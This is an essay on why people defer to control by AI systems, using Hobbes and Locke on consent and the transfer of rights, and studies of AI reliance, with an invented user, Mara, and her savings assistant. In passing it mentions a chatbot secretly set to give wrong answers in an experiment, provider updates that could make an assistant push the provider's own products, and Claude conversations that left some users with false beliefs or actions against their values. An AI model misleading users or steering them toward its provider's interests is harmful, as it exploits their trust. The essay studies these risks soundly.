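# Why Users Defer to Control by AI Systems: Consent, Benefit and the Right to Withdraw

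## What does it mean to defer to an AI system's control?

To defer to someone is to do or believe what they say because they say it, without deciding the matter for oneself. Patients defer to doctors, and drivers to navigation devices. Many people now defer to AI systems on questions about money, health and work, and some of these systems also carry out tasks. An AI system has control when it determines what a person does or what happens in her name. It is a separate question whether anything gives the system authority over her, so that she ought to go along with it. People have long asked the same question about rulers, parents and employers, and most of the concepts for answering it come from political philosophy.

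Mara, an invented user, meets four forms of control after she gives a savings assistant access to her bank accounts. At first it only comments on her spending. Then it tells her which bills to pay and when. Later she lets it move money itself, and every Friday night it shifts whatever she has above £400 into savings. It also enforces a £200 limit on any single purchase, which she set in January, so when she tries to buy a £260 coat in June, it blocks the payment.

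| Form | What the system does | Mara's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Offers a judgement about what she has reason to do and leaves the choice to her | "You could save £150 a month by eating out less" |
| Direction | Tells her to do something and presents the telling as what settles it | "Pay the electricity bill today" |
| Execution | Acts in her name | Moves £90 into savings on Friday night |
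| Override | Stops or reverses a choice of hers | Blocks the £260 coat |

Real products offer some of these functions without the others. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an advice-only service for paying US customers that can read their balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot change anything in the accounts. Customers can disconnect it at any time. Starling, a British bank, went further in March 2026 with an assistant that can also carry out instructions. According to The Paypers' *Starling Bank introduces agentic AI assistant* (2026), it sets up automatic transfers and organises bill payments when a customer asks by voice or text. It also helps customers set up gambling blocks, which are among the clearest overrides a bank offers.

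Wording doesn't reliably show where advice stops and direction starts. In a sample conversation from OpenAI, ChatGPT tells a customer to cap dining at $450 a month. This is phrased as an order, but nothing happens if the customer ignores it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, looks at patterns in the exchange. Its coding rules count "you should", "you need to" and even "I would strongly advise" as directive guidance, and they treat an exchange as delegation when a user keeps asking what to do and the system keeps recommending specific actions. This is a reasonable way to measure how far someone has handed over her decisions, but it leaves open whether she had any duty to follow the answers.

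### Acting for Mara and having authority over her

A right is a claim on how other people behave, and it gives them a matching duty. Mara has a right that strangers leave her money alone, so they have a duty to do so. A duty is something a person must do, not just something it would be sensible to do. A permission lifts a duty, as when Mara lets her sister use her card for groceries. A normative power is the ability to change rights, duties and permissions by some recognised act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives promising and consenting as examples. A person who promises puts a duty on herself, and a person who consents to someone's use of her things gives him a permission he lacked before.

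Advice needs very little of this. Mara must permit the assistant to read her accounts, and that is all.

Execution needs more, but only permission to act for her. The law of agency covers this kind of arrangement, in which one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal). *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies that law to AI systems. An agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions and stay within the scope of the authority granted. "Authority" here means standing to act for Mara in dealings with others, such as her bank or the electricity company. Mara still instructs the agent, so an assistant could have full authority to pay her bills without having any authority to tell her what to do.

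An AI system acting on a user's instructions can still control a good deal, because instructions are always incomplete. *Governing AI Agents* gives the example of a system told to turn a profit within months on an investment of $100,000, with almost no guidance on how to do it. Such a system has to use discretion. When Mara's assistant puts £90 into savings instead of paying down her credit card debt, it makes a choice about her finances that she never considered, relying only on her permission.

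She can also give permission only for what she has the right to permit. In October 2026 several large US banks restricted outside AI agents. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) reports that Citigroup does not let such agents log into customer accounts or make transactions, though some approved services may read account data. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI system authorises. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, a customer's consent to use a tool does not mean that the bank permits the tool's method of access.

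Direction is the case that involves authority over Mara. "Pay the electricity bill today" is more than advice phrased as a command only if the instruction itself gives her a duty to comply, or at least a special kind of reason to.

Override is harder to classify, because it needs some authority over the user only when it holds against her present will. If Mara can lift the £200 limit with a tap, the assistant is carrying out her own standing instruction, and her permission is enough. Now suppose she cannot lift it, and that she agreed to the block in January but objects to it in June. If her agreement was a permission she could take back, she has now done so, and the block requires a right to stop her, and perhaps a duty on her part not to get round it.

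Even then it may not need the authority to command. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, follows the legal philosopher Joseph Raz in holding that the authority to command and the right to coerce are separable. I may have no standing to order my neighbours to stop filling my garden with bonfire smoke, but still have a right to force them to stop by threatening bonfires of my own. A parent may have the authority to tell a child to stay at home but no right to lock the door. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists a thin concept of authority, on which having authority means only being justified in issuing and enforcing directives, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey them.

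### Power, influence and two kinds of authority

The assistant influences Mara whenever it changes what she believes, wants or does. Power is more than influence. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) defines power over someone as the ability to significantly affect her interests, options, beliefs and desires when she cannot do the same in return. For example, the assistant removes an option when it blocks the coat purchase, and it can change Mara's beliefs by showing her a chart of her restaurant bills. Lazar measures power by degree (how large the effects are), scope (how much of a person's life they reach) and concentration (how many people one party can affect). A company that prompts Mara to save an extra £5 has little power over her, but if it sends the same prompt to ten million customers, it has a lot of power over them as a group.

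None of this amounts to practical authority, which is the standing to give directives that others have a duty, or at least a special kind of reason, to follow. A thief with Mara's password has power over her savings but no standing to give her directives.

Someone has epistemic authority on a subject when he is so much better placed to know about it that others have reason to believe what he says. If the assistant has a long record of accurate forecasts and now predicts that Mara's account will be empty by the 28th, she has reason to believe the prediction, but that doesn't settle what she should do about it. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on lawmaking and generative AI, likewise distinguishes epistemic authority, which offers reasons for belief, from practical authority, which offers reasons for action. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems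 already qualify as epistemic authorities because of their demonstrated reliability. He may well be right about cash-flow forecasts, but it would not follow that Mara has a duty to do as the assistant tells her.

### How a directive differs from advice

Good advice points Mara to reasons she already has. If she pays the electricity bill today because the assistant reminded her of a £15 late fee, her reason is the fee. A directive is supposed to give her an additional reason, which is that the assistant issued it. If the directive binds her, she has that reason even when she cannot see the point of paying today, and she would have had the same reason to pay the water bill if the assistant had told her to.

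Philosophers call such reasons content-independent because they depend on who gave the directive, not on what it requires. They still have limits: a manager can set an employee's tasks at work, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the manager's order may not settle questions of danger or moral objection. By the same reasoning, an assistant with authority over the order in which Mara pays her bills would have no authority over whether she lends money to her brother.

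Owens defines a command more exactly, as communicating the intention of putting someone under an obligation by that very communication. A robber who says "hand over the money" uses the same grammar, but he relies on a threat and doesn't need to claim that the cashier owes him anything. People can also be obligated to follow advice. A patient who has promised his insurer to follow his doctor's advice must do so because of the promise, even though the doctor has ordered nothing. Mara's case could easily be similar. If she has promised her husband to stick to the assistant's budget, she owes it to him to do so, but the promise gives the assistant no authority over her.

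Deference is therefore wider than obedience. Owens grants that a person who takes expert advice on a matter he cannot judge also sets aside the contrary reasons he knows of. So Mara may defer completely to an assistant that only advises her. She might also have her own reasons for doing exactly what a real authority tells her, in which case she isn't deferring at all.

### Why Mara goes along, and whether she should

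Mara may accept the assistant's control because the Friday transfers were on by default, because she was tired of thinking about money, or because the first few forecasts came true. A psychologist could test these explanations, but none of them by itself shows that she ought to accept the assistant's control, which would take an argument about rights, duties and reasons.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether an AI system could ever have authority over a human being. It separates this from the question of whether some users will believe that an AI system has such authority, or act as if it did. The paper compares such a system to a child who gives orders to her older siblings. The siblings may choose to play along, but if authority requires moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack, the orders create no obligation.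 Political philosophers use the term *de facto* authority for a ruler whom people generally obey because many of them think the ruler has authority. Confusingly, writers in other fields often call such a ruler "legitimate", as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out.

Philosophers have tried to justify such authority with two kinds of argument. On the transfer account, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, Mara consents to give up some of her right to decide, and another party acquires it. On the benefit account, which Raz developed, a system has authority over Mara where she acts better on the reasons she already has by following it than by deciding for herself.

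How authority begins does not determine how long it lasts. Mara can agree to take a job and later leave by giving notice. She can also voluntarily bind herself by making a promise, but then, as Owens observes, the person she promised decides whether to release her. The benefit of deferring can end without anyone deciding to end it. An assistant that managed Mara's money better than she could while she had a steady salary may do worse once she goes freelance.

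### The company behind the assistant

Earp and colleagues call relationships with AI systems "layered" because they usually involve a third party, the provider, which is the company that builds or runs the system. The provider decides which interactions are possible and how the system responds, and it can change the system or switch it off. After one update, the companion chatbot Replika stopped reciprocating users' sexual advances. An update to Mara's system could similarly lower the Friday threshold from £400 to £250, or make the system start recommending the provider's own savings account. However, someone who runs an openly available model on her own computer has most of this control herself.

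For Lazar, who holds the power depends on who effectively controls the system. If its designers or deployers do, the power is theirs and the system is their tool. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, at a speed and scale beyond their control, the system itself may exercise power, and he counts ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. By this test, a fixed £400 rule is an exercise of the provider's power over Mara, or of her own if she chose the figure. In a free-ranging conversation about whether she can afford to change jobs, the system itself may be exercising power.

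It is harder to say that the software has authority. *The Death of the Legal Author* takes from Raz two practical requirements for even claiming authority. One must be able to get directives to the people concerned, and they must be able to identify the directives without going back over the reasons for and against. The paper adds a third requirement, the capacity to issue directives. "Pay £84 to the electricity company today" reaches Mara and is clear. A company can intend to oblige her and communicate that intention, as Owens's definition requires, but it is much more doubtful whether software can.

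Owens argues that a binding command shifts responsibility for the result to whoever gave it. A soldier who confiscates a car under orders can refer the angry owner to his officer, but he could not do so if the officer had only asked him to take it. Suppose the assistant directs Mara to pay her credit card before her rent, and her landlord complains. If AI systems are not moral agents, she cannot refer him to the assistant. On Owens's account, "the AI's authority" over her would have to be the provider's authority, and the provider would have to answer for what she did on its instructions. OpenAI, for example, tells customers that its finance service does not replace professional financial advice, which falls well short of accepting that responsibility.

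## Why do people accept control by AI systems in practice?

Mara could have several reasons for leaving her savings assistant in charge of her money. Perhaps she thought about it in January and decided to hand the job over. She may expect to save more than she would on her own. She may trust the assistant without having thought much about it, or she may just be used to it. Or she may have no practical alternative, because she cannot afford a financial adviser and nobody she knows is good with money. Researchers have some evidence on these causes from surveys, laboratory experiments and records of how people use AI products. Surveys show what people say they would do. Experiments can show that one thing causes another, though usually in an artificial task. Usage records show what people did, but seldom why.

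### Trust in automation

*Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (Milella and Cabitza, 2026) surveyed 610 people in Italy about their willingness to treat AI as an authority. "Algority" is the paper's word for a person's tendency to give algorithms the epistemic authority she might otherwise give a human expert. The questionnaire went first to computer science students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, and respondents then recruited others (snowball sampling). Over 60% of the sample was under 26. Respondents answered between November 2022 and January 2024, before consumers could easily get AI agents to carry out tasks for them.

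The questionnaire measured trust in automation with five items, the belief that machines perform perfectly with nine ("Automated systems have 100% perfect performance"), and moral attitudes towards authority in general with six ("All children must learn respect for authority"). Respondents then answered questions about imaginary situations. For example, they said whether they would take the route their navigation system recommended or the one a friend suggested, and whether they would want a human, an AI system or both to judge a criminal case, interview them for a job or assess their credit.

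Trust in automation was the best predictor of deference. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, it correlated at 0.26 with willingness to see AI replace experts, at 0.22 with the view that AI is reliable in delicate matters, at 0.18 with a preference for AI in criminal judgement and at 0.16 with following the navigation system. Belief in perfect performance correlated somewhat more weakly. People with more respect for authority in general weren't more deferential to AI, and were slightly less willing to let it judge a criminal case.

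All of these correlations are weak. Even 0.26 corresponds to only about 7% of the variation in people's ranked answers. Milella and Cabitza describe the practical implications of their results as minimal. When they split the sample into people with higher and lower trust, the two groups' attitudes to replacing experts differed too little to rule out chance. The correlations also don't show that trust causes deference, since a general liking for technology could produce both.

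In sensitive cases, respondents tended to prefer decisions made by a human and an AI system together, such as a human judge with AI support, although the paper gives no percentages for this. In the criminal case, people who wanted a joint decision trusted automation more than people who wanted a human to decide alone. People who trust AI more may therefore still want a human to share the decision.

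### Deciding to hand something over

People who use AI agents at least choose to give them a task. In July 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, released a browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can operate websites, send emails and make purchases. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed usage records from 9 July to 22 October 2025, covering millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries. To find out what people delegated, they used software to classify all the requests for action made by a random sample of 100,000 users of the agent. They counted only requests in which the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another application, which ruled out ordinary web searches. They also left out business customers, incognito sessions and people who had opted out of letting Perplexity keep their data for training.

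Productivity tasks, such as editing documents and managing accounts or email, made up 36% of the requests. Learning and research made up 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Over half of the requests (55%) were for personal purposes, 30% were for work and 16% for education. In a checked set of 1,000 queries, the classifier matched the checked labels 89% of the time for topic and 81% for specific task, so the topic figures are more reliable than the task figures. Most requests seem to have been for chores. Investments and banking was a separate category, but not one of the most common.

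A chore can still involve many small decisions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of the technical and safety features of AI agents, notes that Comet works on its own once a user has started it, whereas ChatGPT's agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. Someone who asks Comet to buy a cheap pair of running shoes has decided to get shoes but may have left the choice of shop and brand to the assistant.

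The Comet records cannot show why people delegated these tasks. One of the paper's sample requests is "unsubscribe me from all promotional emails that I receive more than twice per month". The person who typed this may have thought the assistant would be faster, hated the job, or just wanted to try a new product. The classifier worked from descriptions of what users wanted done, which do not include their reasons for delegating it. Yang and colleagues also found that users tended to stick with the same topic from one request to the next, but this might be due to satisfaction or habit.

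Differences between groups of users don't establish why people accept control either. People who had access to Comet from the first day made nine times as many agent requests, on average, as those who got access at the general release on 2 October. But they had about five times as long to make them, and many were paying $200 a month for Perplexity's most expensive subscription. Five of the paper's six authors worked at Perplexity, which gave them access to the data but also has an interest in how people see its product.

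Conversations with chatbots reveal a little more about motives, because people sometimes explain what they want. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and academic colleagues, covers 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 with the consumer version of Anthropic's model Claude. One Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest on several four-level scales, from "none" to "severe". Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale.

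The study was looking for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. The paper distinguishes this from deference, which it does not regard as harmful in itself. Three of its measures are nevertheless useful for studying deference. Anthropic, in its own summary of the research, gives approximately these rates:

| What the user does | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
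|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over judgements about values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Hands over actions or decisions that involve her values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Treats Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Asking Claude "should I send this now?" is a mild case of handing over a decision, and leaving many decisions in different parts of one's life to Claude is a severe case. Users who treat Claude as an authority range from those who say "you're the expert on this" to those who say "I submit to your wisdom completely". Surprisingly, severe cases of treating Claude as an authority outnumbered moderate ones. Role-play may partly explain this, since the conversations in which users called Claude "Master" included creative role-play and pet-play. Most users who treated Claude as an authority cast it as an expert, mentor or adviser.

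Users who handed over moral judgements had nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?". Those who handed over actions often asked Claude to write a message and then accepted it with a reply like "perfect". Anthropic concludes that Claude did not push people into giving up their agency and that they were "voluntarily ceding it". The requests were voluntary in that Claude did not force anyone to make them, but a person who asks "what should I do?" may only want an opinion. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they usually could not see whether the person followed Claude's advice.

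### Expecting a better answer

People followed machines too readily long before there were chatbots. In the 1990s psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to make mistakes by relying on an automated aid. A person may overlook a problem because the aid gave no warning, or do the wrong thing because the aid prompted it. Other researchers found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people rejected an algorithm's advice after seeing it make errors. *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence* (Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) places extreme aversion and extreme complacency at opposite ends of a spectrum. Much of the older work concerned aids that did one narrow job, so it is useful mainly as history.

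The best recent laboratory evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a Wharton School preprint that reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using AI to think. In cognitive offloading, a person gives part of a task to a tool but keeps reasoning about it herself, as she might with a calculator. In what they call cognitive surrender, she accepts the AI system's answer as her own with little or no checking.

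Participants answered seven questions from a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, at random, each with a short explanation. Participants were free to ignore its answers.

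People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including questions on which they did not consult it. They consulted it only a little over half the time, but when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The figure of 79.8% probably overstates how far people deferred. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random. The chatbot's errors lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, or roughly one extra mistake in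 every seven questions.

The participants may still have had good reason to consult the chatbot. Someone who had usually gotten correct answers from chatbots could reasonably expect the same from this one, and had no way of knowing that the experimenters had arranged for it to be wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that it can be rational to surrender to a system that performs better. Many participants probably expected a benefit, but the experimenters measured their answers and did not ask why they had followed the chatbot.

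Some other results are harder to explain as a sensible judgement about benefit. People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers, averaging 77.0% compared with 65.3% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall reliably when more of its answers were wrong. People who reported greater trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. In the third experiment, participants earned rewards for correct answers and received feedback after each question. This may have weakened the effect somewhat, but wrong answers from the chatbot still made people less accurate. However, a seven-question test gives people little time to learn, and they might become more careful after months of use.

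Usage evidence also suggests that people can later change their minds about whether they benefited. The research on Claude included a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions received more positive ratings than average. But ratings were below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted against their own values as a result. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, then written things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had adopted false beliefs, by contrast, continued to rate their conversations highly. A good rating is therefore weak evidence that someone was right to defer. The ratings also have limits as a sample, since people who leave them may not be typical and those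 who regretted what they did may never have come back to say so.

### Having nobody else to ask

Some people turn to AI because they lack other help. *Who's in Charge?* includes an analysis of 3,850 conversations in which users showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude. Around 25% of these users appeared to have no working human support, because the people who might have helped were absent or estranged, or because the user had rejected their help. Most of the others had some support and used Claude to fill the gaps. A smaller number relied on Claude despite having plenty of support.

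In the most severe cases, users asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Some were distressed about reaching their message limit, and some said that therapy had not helped them in six years. Users who had become emotionally attached to Claude most often gave it the role of a substitute therapist.

These figures are rough because a Claude model produced them by coding 70 summaries of groups of conversations, and the researchers found during development that such summaries did not always match the conversations exactly. It's also unclear whether reliance or isolation came first. A person might rely on Claude because she has lost touch with her friends, or lose touch with them because she spends her evenings with Claude. Someone who rejects therapy after six years had an alternative, but perhaps not a useful one.

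People may have little choice at work too, because an employer can decide which tools its staff use. The Comet study offers no evidence about this because it excluded business customers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, covers individual users, organisations and OpenAI's own workers. OpenAI sets no limits on how much its workers use AI, and they share a lot of knowledge about how to use it, so they are a good example of what people do when few obstacles remain. However, usage records do not show whether someone could reasonably have refused to use Codex.

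### What resembles consent, and what resembles a judgement of benefit

Deliberately handing over a task is the closest of these causes to consent. When someone tells Comet to clear out her inbox, she knowingly permits it to act for her, although the permission is valid only if she understood what she was agreeing to and could have refused. As with Mara's bill payments, this does not give Comet the right to instruct her. Asking Claude for its opinion on a break-up does not give Claude that right either. "I submit to your wisdom completely" sounds like an agreement to obey, but such statements are rare, and some are probably part of a game.

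Expecting a better result resembles judging that one benefits, as when Mara leaves the Friday transfers on because her savings have grown faster since January. But on the benefit account, the assistant's authority depends on whether she actually does better by following it, and she could be wrong about that. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, someone who followed the chatbot to a wrong answer may have had the same expectation as someone who followed it to a right one.

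Trust is harder to classify as either consent or a judgement about benefit. If Mara trusts the assistant because it has forecast her bills correctly for six months, her trust reflects evidence that it benefits her. But a person can also trust AI in general without knowing how well a particular system performs. The questions in the Italian survey were about automation in general, and in the Wharton experiment, participants with higher trust followed more of the chatbot's mistakes. This kind of trust involves little judgement about benefit, and it isn't consent, because a person can trust a system without agreeing to anything.

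Accepting control out of habit takes even less thought. If the transfers were on by default and Mara has never opened the settings, she didn't choose them and hasn't compared them with anything. Much the same is true of someone who accepts requests for approval without reading them because she has seen so many. None of these studies separates habit from satisfaction, so they don't show how common habit is.

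People with no practical alternative may agree to use an AI system and be better off for using it. A lonely person who talks to Claude at two in the morning might well be right that it is better than talking to nobody. But Claude's advice about her marriage could still be worse than her own judgement, and the benefit account depends on this second comparison. Her agreement is also weaker evidence of what she wants than it would be if she had a friend to call.

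No study has measured how much each cause contributes to deference, and in most cases several probably act together. But the Wharton experiment shows that people often defer without consent or benefit. Participants had agreed to take a test with an optional chatbot but had not given it the right to decide their answers. Following it left them worse off when it was wrong. Some may have reasonably guessed that it would help, but this explanation is less convincing for all of them, because feedback did not remove the effect in the third experiment.

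## How could a transfer of rights create authority?

When Mara sells her bicycle, she gives up the right to ride it and the buyer gains that right. Transfer accounts of authority treat her right to decide what she does in much the same way. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known version in *Leviathan*, published in 1651 as the English Civil War ended. He wanted to explain why subjects must obey a government, a much bigger question than whether Mara should obey a savings assistant. But he worked through the steps one at a time, while people who talk about "consent" usually treat them as a single step.

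### Giving up a right

Hobbes (1651), in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, begins with people who have no government. Each has a "right of nature", a liberty to do whatever he judges useful for staying alive, but others have no duty to let him do it. If Mara and a stranger both have this right to the same apple, neither does wrong by taking it. Everyone has this right to everything, even to other people's bodies, so nobody is safe. Hobbes therefore thinks that rational people should give up some of this right, provided that others do the same.

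To lay down a right, in Hobbes's sense, is to give up the liberty to hinder someone else from using his own right. The other person gains no new right, because he already had a right to the apple and Mara has only got out of his way. She renounces her right if she doesn't care who benefits, and transfers it if she wants a particular person to benefit. In both cases she then has a duty not to hinder whoever benefits. If she grabs the apple after all, she undoes her own voluntary act, which Hobbes compares to a debater contradicting what he said at the start.

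To transfer a right, a person must signal the transfer in words or actions, and someone must accept it. The tense of the words can matter. A man who says "I will that this be yours tomorrow" has now transferred the right to have it tomorrow, but if he says "I will give it to you tomorrow", he has promised a gift and transferred nothing. Anyone who transfers a right also transfers the means of enjoying it, as far as he can, so the seller of a mill may not divert the stream that drives it. He also cannot transfer the same right again to someone else. By these rules, if Mara had transferred to her assistant's provider the right to decide where her savings go, she could not lock the provider out of the account or later give the same right to a rival company.

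She would keep some rights whatever she said. Hobbes believes that every voluntary act aims at some good for the person who does it, and concludes that no one's words can mean he has given up the right to resist people who come to kill, wound or imprison him. If someone seems to say this, Hobbes thinks he did not understand how his words would be interpreted.

### Making another person's acts one's own

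In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16, Hobbes describes a different operation, in which an "actor" speaks or acts for another person, the "author". The author owns what the actor says and does, meaning that he answers for it. Authority is the right to do an act, and the actor gets it by commission from the person whose right it is. An agreement the actor makes binds the author as if he had made it himself, but only if it falls within the commission. Anyone who deals with an actor without checking his authority does so at his own risk.

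In ordinary life, a person can easily give up a right without authorising anyone, or authorise someone without giving up a right. Suppose Mara gives her old car to her brother. She has no right to take it back, but she doesn't have to answer for his parking fines. Now suppose she keeps the car and authorises her sister to sell it for at least £3,000. If her sister signs a contract to sell it for £3,200, Mara is bound by that contract. Until then, she can still drive the car, sell it herself or tell her sister to stop.

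Hobbes's subjects both give up a right and authorise a ruler. In *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*, chapter 17, each person says to every other, "I Authorise and give up my Right of Governing my selfe", to one man or assembly, on condition that the other person does the same. That man or assembly becomes the sovereign, and the subjects submit their judgements to the sovereign's. Hobbes thinks nothing weaker would keep the peace, because agreements with no force behind them are only words, and people who each follow their own judgement cannot defend themselves together.

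Hobbes's account leaves subjects with almost no grounds for complaint against the sovereign. In *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, chapter 18, he first argues that the sovereign cannot break the covenant, because the subjects made it with one another and he promised them nothing. He then argues that the sovereign cannot injure a subject, because every subject is the author of everything the sovereign does, and someone who acts by another person's authority does that person no injury. A subject who complains of injury is therefore complaining about his own act, and Hobbes holds that nobody can injure himself.

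Hobbes uses "injury" as a technical term for injustice, as course notes from Pomona College explain. He has no doubt that sovereigns can harm people and even act wickedly. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, he discusses the biblical King David, who had his soldier Uriah killed. Hobbes says that David wronged God but not Uriah, because Uriah had given him the right to do as he pleased.

Acting on someone's authority probably doesn't rule out wronging her. Suppose Mara's sister sells the car to her own boyfriend for £3,000 after a neighbour offered £5,000. The sale is within the terms Mara set, so it binds her, but she can still complain that her sister cheated her. Hobbes can rule out such a complaint against the sovereign only because his sovereign has unlimited authority and has promised nothing in return. Mara would be very unwise to authorise anyone on those terms.

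### Authorising someone is not agreeing to obey him

Hobbes himself says that authorising the sovereign does not oblige a subject to obey every command. In chapter 21 he writes that the words "I Authorise, or take upon me, all his actions" place "no restriction at all" on the subject's former liberty. A man who allows the sovereign to kill him has not promised to kill himself when ordered to. Any duty to carry out a dangerous order comes from the purpose for which people set up the sovereign, peace and defence, so a subject may refuse unless his refusal would defeat that purpose.

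Odzuck (2024), in *The puzzle of the sovereign's smile*, notes that Hobbes added authorisation to his theory late and that it does not appear in his earlier political works, *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive*. Critics have complained since Hobbes's lifetime that chapter 21 of *Leviathan* contradicts the unconditional submission of chapter 17, where subjects authorise "all his actions", meaning the sovereign's. Odzuck replies that Hobbes tells his readers to interpret such formulas by their purpose. People make the covenant to preserve themselves, so on this reading the formula never bound them to anything that would defeat this aim.

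Part of the contradiction disappears even without this principle, because the covenant contains two verbs. "Authorise" makes the sovereign's acts the subject's own, and "give up" takes away the subject's liberty. The remark about "no restriction at all" concerns only authorising. Hobbes does not always keep the two separate, however. In the same chapter he says that asking what rights people pass away is "all one" with asking what liberty they deny themselves by owning the sovereign's actions. Odzuck also describes authorising as a way of transferring a right. But Hobbes's own example depends on the distinction, since letting someone kill me is plainly different from promising to kill myself.

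The same distinction explains why an assistant can have authority to pay Mara's bills but none over Mara.

### What nobody can give away

John Locke, writing about forty years after Hobbes, agreed that legitimate rule requires consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that people have an equal natural right to freedom, so no adult is by nature subject to anyone else's commands. In section 95 of his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke concludes that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. He also allows consent to be tacit, which matters for services people join without reading the terms.

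However, Locke puts a stricter limit on what consent can do. In section 23 he argues that nobody can give another person more power than he has himself. Locke thinks a man has no right to take his own life, so he cannot give anyone else absolute power over it, even by agreement. The same limit applies to governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his view that consent cannot empower any authority "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects.

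Hobbes and Locke would both reject some extreme agreements, but for different reasons. Suppose Mara signs a statement letting the provider stop her from buying food for as long as it likes. Hobbes would say that she cannot have meant it, while Locke would say that her intention doesn't matter because she never had that power over her own life to give. Locke's objection is harder to overcome, since a provider could try to answer Hobbes with a longer explanation and a second signature. It also applies to less extreme cases. If Mara looks after £300 that belongs to her son, she has no right to spend it on herself, so she cannot transfer that right to anyone else.

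### Four things Mara could do in January

If Mara "gave the assistant control", she may have given a permission, delegated a task, promised to obey or made a full transfer of her rights. Suppose that a few months later £480 goes from her account to a builder who has not finished her fence. The table treats the provider as the other party because whether software can hold a right is a separate question.

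| What Mara does | What she could still do | What she would owe | Who would answer for the £480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission:** "You may move my money" | Everything she could do before, including withdrawing the permission | Nothing | The provider for the payment, and Mara for giving it access |
| **Delegation:** "Pay my bills for me" | Pay bills herself, overrule the assistant or end the arrangement | To stand by payments made within her instructions | Mara to the builder, and the provider to Mara if it was careless |
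| **Promise to obey:** "I'll pay whatever you tell me to" | Refuse, but only by breaking her promise | Obedience about bills, until the provider releases her | Mara, unless she also became the provider's agent |
| **Full transfer:** "My savings are yours to manage now" | Complain or offer advice | Not to interfere | The provider, unless she also authorised its acts |

A permission changes very little. Mara has not undertaken to keep any money in the account or to leave the permission in place.

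With delegation, the payment counts as hers because the provider makes it in her name, so her instructions matter. If she told the assistant never to pay more than £200 without asking, the payment to the builder exceeded its authority, and on Hobbes's account it was not her act.

If Mara instead promises to obey, the provider tells her to pay the builder, and she makes the payment herself. She is still able to refuse, and her bank would treat her no differently if she did, but she would wrong the provider.

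A user who fully transfers the right to manage her savings does not take on a duty to obey the provider. She must not interfere with its management, just as she must leave her brother's car alone, but she doesn't have to do anything it says. To give it a power of command, she would have to transfer her power to put herself under duties, which she uses whenever she makes a promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a subject who consents to a government takes on a duty and also transfers part of her original power to regulate her own life, so that the government can create further duties for her.

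If Mara fully transferred her savings to the provider and also authorised whatever it did with them, she would be in the position of Hobbes's subject. She could not stop the payment to the builder, but it would still count as her own act. So it matters whether she has authorised the provider, transferred a right to it, or done both.

### An agreement that creates a boss

A promise to obey is the most plausible source of practical authority among these acts, but an ordinary promise may not be enough. *Authority and Agreement* (Owens 2026) examines this problem using employment. Most people accept that a boss can have authority over employees and that this authority depends on the employees' agreement.

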